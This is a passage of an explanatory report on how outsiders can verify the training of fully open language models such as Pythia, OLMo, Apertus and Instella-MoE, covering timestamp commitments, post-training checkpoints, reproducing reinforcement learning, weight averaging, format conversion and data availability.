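Showing that a training run began after a certain date requires a value nobody could have known before then, such as the result of a public lottery draw. Choi and colleagues let the developer choose the number $r$ in their seed formula. If a lottery draw supplied $r$ instead, the starting weights and the data order could not exist before the draw. If the draw was on 1 March and the developer published the hash of the final checkpoint on 1 June, the whole run had to fit into three months. If honest training would have kept the developer's machines busy for most of that time, little time was left to alter the record.

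### What the dates of real releases show

It is unclear whether any developer of a fully open model has posted hashes, logs or checkpoints while training was still under way. In some releases, such as K2 Horizon, the final checkpoint came out before the intermediate ones. Ai2's OLMo 2 logs are public now, but that does not show that outsiders could follow the run as it happened.

Upload dates are weak evidence of when a checkpoint was made. Hugging Face repositories use git, a version-control system in which the computer that makes a change supplies its date, so the date can be wrong. Even a correct date shows only when somebody uploaded a file. If a developer uploads 154 checkpoints in one week, the dates do not show the order in which they were trained. Files from early steps can also be newer than the finished model without any deception, as with Ai2's extra early checkpoints for the smallest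 OLMo 2 model.

Other people's copies are better evidence because the developer cannot change them. For example, the hashes of the University of Massachusetts copy of Pythia 2.8B would establish what EleutherAI was offering by April 2025, even if the repository has since changed. Shavit suggests that companies routinely publish hashed records of their large training runs, although this would not rule out their having trained other models in secret.

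Pythia has something close to an early commitment, though probably an unintended one. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models from the original suite and the 2023 retraining match the same two data orders. EleutherAI had therefore settled on those orders before it trained the second suite, and could not have arranged them to suit the new weights. Someone with a copy of the original models from before April 2023 could confirm the dates. The wrongly documented 2.8B model also counts against forgery, because a developer who had tailored the data order to the weights would hardly have published one that did not match and left it uncorrected for years.

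## Changes that pretraining checkpoints cannot show

Most people use weights that have changed since pretraining. Developers train the base model further so that it follows instructions, sometimes average several versions of it, and convert the result to a format that common software can load. Pretraining checkpoints cannot show changes made to the weights during these steps, even if every checkpoint is genuine and a checker has rerun the last pretraining segment.

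### One checkpoint per stage

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations. In preference training, usually done with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

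*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists six released checkpoints, one from the end of each stage from pretraining to RL. Ai2 and the Apertus project also publish checkpoints from the end of each post-training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use the information they contain, lists the repositories for OLMo 3 7B and the smaller Apertus model.

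| Model | Checkpoints after the base model, in training order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | SFT, DPO, final model after RL |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | SFT, DPO, final model after RL |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | Final models only, one for each of five task mixtures |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, RL, DPO, final model after charter alignment |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT, RL, final model after DPO |
| Instella-MoE | SFT, DPO, final model after RL |

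Some releases may also include checkpoints from within the training stages. Apertus keeps its "major" checkpoints as branches, and StefanHex found that the RL version of one OLMo 2 model seemed to have intermediate checkpoints. It is unclear whether Ai2 published any for OLMo 3's RL runs.

When a release has only one checkpoint per stage, many training steps can separate one checkpoint from the next. Xu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight Apertus model on about 159 billion tokens of SFT data at 4.2 million tokens per step, or about 38,000 steps. They then ran a second round of SFT on longer texts for 4,200 steps, but they list only one SFT repository.

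The published checkpoint may also be the best of several attempts. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 Think model, Ai2 ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates in parallel, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and choosing checkpoints. Anyone checking how the final weights were made has to know which runs contributed to them.

Apart from this, a checker can rerun SFT and ordinary DPO much like pretraining, because the data exist before the stage begins. This holds even when an earlier model helped to choose the data. Xu and colleagues trained an auxiliary model to find out which prompts needed worked solutions, but a rerun does not need that model because they publish the finished SFT mixture. Instella-MoE's preference stage is especially short, with about 440 steps covering three quarters of a pass over 150,000 pairs in batches of 256.

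### Why reinforcement learning is hard to rerun

Let $s_t$ be the weights and optimizer state at step $t$, and $b_t$ the batch. In pretraining, the developer can publish every batch, and each step computes:

$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,\,b_t)$$

In RL, the batch consists of answers that the model has just written:

$$b_t=G(s_t,\,p_t,\,z_t)$$

Here $p_t$ stands for the prompts and $z_t$ for the random numbers the program uses to pick each token. Because $b_t$ now depends on $s_t$, a rounding difference in the weights can also change the training data.

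Suppose the program picks the word "so" whenever its random number is below the probability the model gives that word. In the original run the probability is 0.50003 and the random number is 0.50002, so the program picks "so". In the rerun, rounding makes the probability 0.50001, and the program picks another word. Everything after that word may differ, including the final answer and its score. If this happened to one token in 100,000, about 10% of 10,000-token answers would differ. In a batch of 512 such answers, about 49 would differ at the first step.

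Many developers run RL asynchronously, with some machines writing answers while others update the weights, so fixing the random numbers would not be enough to reproduce a run. In the first of Instella-MoE's two RL stages, the answers came from weights that were one step old, and the program carried unfinished answers over to the next step. The contents of each batch therefore depended on how fast the machines ran.

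Post-training can also depend on other models. In the preference stage, the smaller Apertus model generated 12 answers to each of about 243,000 prompts, and an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, selected the best and worst of each set. In the charter stage that followed, Qwen3.6-27B commented on the answers, and the Apertus model learned from the comments. A rerun would need Qwen3.6-27B to produce the same outputs.

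Instella-MoE has a more basic gap, because its six released checkpoints leave out the specialist model used in the final stage of training. Liu and colleagues used RL to train this specialist to follow instructions, but it got worse at mathematics. They then went back to the DPO checkpoint and trained it to imitate the specialist on instruction prompts and the original DPO checkpoint on all others. To check this final stage, an outsider would first have to repeat 1,400 steps of RL, and would end up with a somewhat different specialist.

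Computing power is also an obstacle. Ai2 made OLMo 3.1 Think by continuing its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 uses to estimate OLMo 3's cost, repeating that extension alone would cost about $226,000.

Most of the difficulty would go away if developers published every answer in the order of use, with its score, because a checker could then feed the answers to the training program as fixed batches. The files would be small. The first RL stage of Instella-MoE used at most 717,000 answers of up to 16,384 tokens each, or at most 47 gigabytes at four bytes per token. A mixture-of-experts model needs one more record, because the program that writes the answers and the program that trains on them can send the same token to different experts. Liu and colleagues save the choice of experts during the run and replay it in training.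 For the same Instella-MoE stage, with 6 experts in each of 26 layers and one byte per choice, this record would take up to 1.8 terabytes.

Xu and colleagues publish the answers used in their offline preference pairs, but they list no datasets from RL or the online stages. Liu and colleagues list only the dataset that supplied the prompts.

A dishonest developer could add answers that the model never wrote, but a checker could test for this. When a program samples tokens strictly according to the model's probabilities, the average of $-\ln p$ over the chosen tokens should match the expected value calculated from those probabilities. If the model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected value is $0.9\times0.105+0.1\times2.303\approx0.32$. Text from another source usually has a higher average. The checker would need the weights that generated the answers, so the test works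 only if the developer saves checkpoints during the RL stage as well as at its end.

### Averages with missing parts

Ai2 published the three runs behind the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, so anyone can repeat the averaging. Liu and colleagues also made the mid-training version of Instella-MoE by averaging three runs, which were trained on slightly different mixtures. The averaged model scored 80.9 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 79.1 to 79.7 for the separate runs. But those three runs are not on the list of released checkpoints, so an outsider would have to train on about 304 billion tokens, 4% as many as in pretraining, to repeat the averaging.

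An unpublished run leaves the developer free to claim almost anything about the average. If $W$ is the released model and $A$ and $B$ are two honest runs, there is always a third set of weights that makes the sum come out right:

$$C=3W-A-B$$

If the developer has to publish $C$, the edit is easier to find, because it must be three times as large in that run as in the average.

For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model, Ai2 did two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each and merged the resulting models. Its OLMo-core training library includes the merging tool, and Ai2 says it releases all the intermediate checkpoints from base training. If these include the final checkpoints of both runs, an outsider can repeat the merge in minutes.

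### Conversion, settings and precision

Training programs save weights in their own formats, and developers convert them to the format Hugging Face's software reads. OLMo-core converts in both directions, so someone checking a release can convert one of Ai2's training checkpoints and compare the result with the published file.

Two models with the same weights can still perform differently. Xu and colleagues found that the conversion they used for evaluations silently dropped a setting for position embeddings, which tell the model where each token stands in the text. The converted models did worse than the checkpoints they came from. Comparing the weights would not have revealed the problem, because the lost setting was a number in a configuration file.

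The tokenizer and the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads, also affect behaviour but are not part of the weights. When a conversation has no system message, the released Apertus template adds a short one that names the model and the kinds of input it accepts. Xu and colleagues document this and print the message. Someone with access to the hosting account could replace it with a different instruction without changing the weights. These files are short enough to read, and a checker should compare them along with the weights.

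Even a model's developers can miss a faulty setting. Xu and colleagues left the charter stage out of the larger Apertus model's training because it had made the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to tokenizer settings that differed between two training runs.

The Apertus developers also deliberately deleted the 135,368 rows of output weights for image, audio and reserved tokens, because the released models can read images and audio but produce only text. The deletion does not change the scores for text tokens. But the first stage of the continued pretraining used image and audio tokens as targets, so nobody can rerun it from a checkpoint without those rows. It is unclear whether the checkpoints in the branches still have them.

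Publishing can also round the weights, because training programs commonly keep each weight in 32 bits, while the published copy often has 16. In bf16, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding moves a weight of that size by up to 0.00003. Across 2.8 billion such weights, rounding alone would put the published file about 0.9 away from the original. The best Pythia 2.8B rerun missed by 2.36.

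A useful change to the weights can be very small. The learning rate in Instella-MoE's preference stage started at 0.00000008 and fell steadily over about 440 steps. If that stage used Adam, as pretraining did, no weight is likely to have moved by more than about 0.00002. Yet the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 40.9 to 46.8, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.5 to 77.1. If the developer also publishes the 32-bit weights, a checker can round them and require an exact match, which leaves no room for even a change this small.

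A developer may also replace a file after release. K2-V2 came out in December 2025, but Ai2 says it tested the model with an updated pretraining checkpoint uploaded on 22 January 2026. Someone who downloaded the model in December may have different weights under the same name.

### Whether the data can still be obtained

Every check on Pythia that uses the data order needs the Pile. The Pile includes Books3, a collection of pirated books that its original host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. The 2026 reruns used EleutherAI's tokenized copy, which was therefore still available to outsiders. If it disappeared, only people who had already saved a copy could run these checks.

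For OLMo 3, Ai2 publishes the exact tokens for each stage of base training and the larger pools it selected them from. The pretraining pool alone holds 9 trillion tokens.

For Apertus 1.5, outsiders have the download scripts and processing recipes as well as the list of datasets. Xu and colleagues needed the recipes themselves, because some datasets were on temporary storage and the computing centre's automatic clean-up deleted parts of the tokenized text partway through the project. They rebuilt everything from the scripts.

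An outsider who tries this years later may not be able to recover all the data. Some of the image datasets are lists of web addresses, and pages disappear. When a site owner opts out, the recipe also excludes copies of the site from earlier years. This rule removed about 2% of one large collection. Anyone who applies the recipe with a newer list of opt-out requests will get less text than the developers had.

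Even a small gap in the data can change the order of the rest. Xu and colleagues fixed the list of datasets before each stage began, because a change partway through would have made the program repeat or skip documents without warning. Someone checking the run without one of the datasets faces the same problem and may get different batches from the first step.

### Searching the data

Searching a corpus for a known phrase takes little computing power. Pythia's vocabulary is small enough that each token fits in two bytes, so the whole Pile is about 670 gigabytes. A disk that reads one gigabyte per second can read that in 11 minutes. OLMo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens need four bytes each in the usual format, or about 24 terabytes, which the same disk can read in between six and seven hours. Turning the tokens back into text before searching is safer, because the same phrase can split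 into different tokens depending on what comes before it. Islam and Zaman also point to Data Portraits, a 2023 method for checking whether a text is in a corpus.

Published checkpoints, logs and data order help only someone who knows what to look for. Rerunning the training does not reveal harmful examples in the published data, because the rerun trains on the same examples.

Reading samples of the data finds problems that nobody thought to search for. Xu and colleagues noticed that their pretrained model sometimes repeated odd instructions when shown an image. The cause was a public set of image captions, some of which still contained pieces of the prompt given to the model that wrote them. Automatic checks on the whole dataset had missed this. In a public set of safety examples, the developers found refusals of harmless requests and some harmful answers to dangerous ones, and had another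 model rewrite the answers.

### Text written by other models

Much of the training data for recent fully open models comes from models that are not fully open. According to *Open and Shut*, a newsletter post about what "open" should mean, Ai2 used the open-weight model Qwen to write some of its mathematics data. It also used reasoning traces from the closed model GPT-4 for some of the harder problems. The post's author would count a dataset as open if a model only helped to filter it, but is less sure about text that a closed model wrote. One reader replied that an open corpus should leave such text out.

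A rerun to check the weights can use published text like any other data, no matter who wrote it. But an outsider cannot find out how the text was produced. If an open-weight model wrote it, the test described for RL answers can show whether it plausibly came from that model. Xu and colleagues name the four open-weight models that wrote the reasoning traces in their data, so someone could try this. With a closed model, nobody outside the company has the probabilities required for the test, and the company may have retired the version that wrote the text.

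Text written by another model can carry over that model's habits. Xu and colleagues found answers in a multilingual dataset that still named EuroLLM, a different model, as the speaker. They could not simply delete the name, so they had other models write new answers. A slant in how the writing model handles some subject would be much harder to notice than a name, and a closed model's developer could have put it there without Ai2 or anyone else knowing.

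### Who looks

Outsiders use these records. *Represented but misread* follows three base models through each stage of post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to regional varieties of a language, uses the stage checkpoints of several OLMo models. It also lists the exact version of each open model downloaded for the study in late September and early October 2026. That list would help show whether Ai2 or an intruder had later replaced one of those files.

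But neither study was looking for tampering, and comparing how models behave after each stage would probably not reveal a small edit. A calculation of a few minutes by Kuditipudi and colleagues, using the published data order, showed that the deduplicated Pythia 2.8B model was mislabelled, but by then the model had been public for about two years. Repeating the OLMo 2 average or converting an OLMo 3 training checkpoint would also take little time, but it is unclear whether anyone has done either and published the result.
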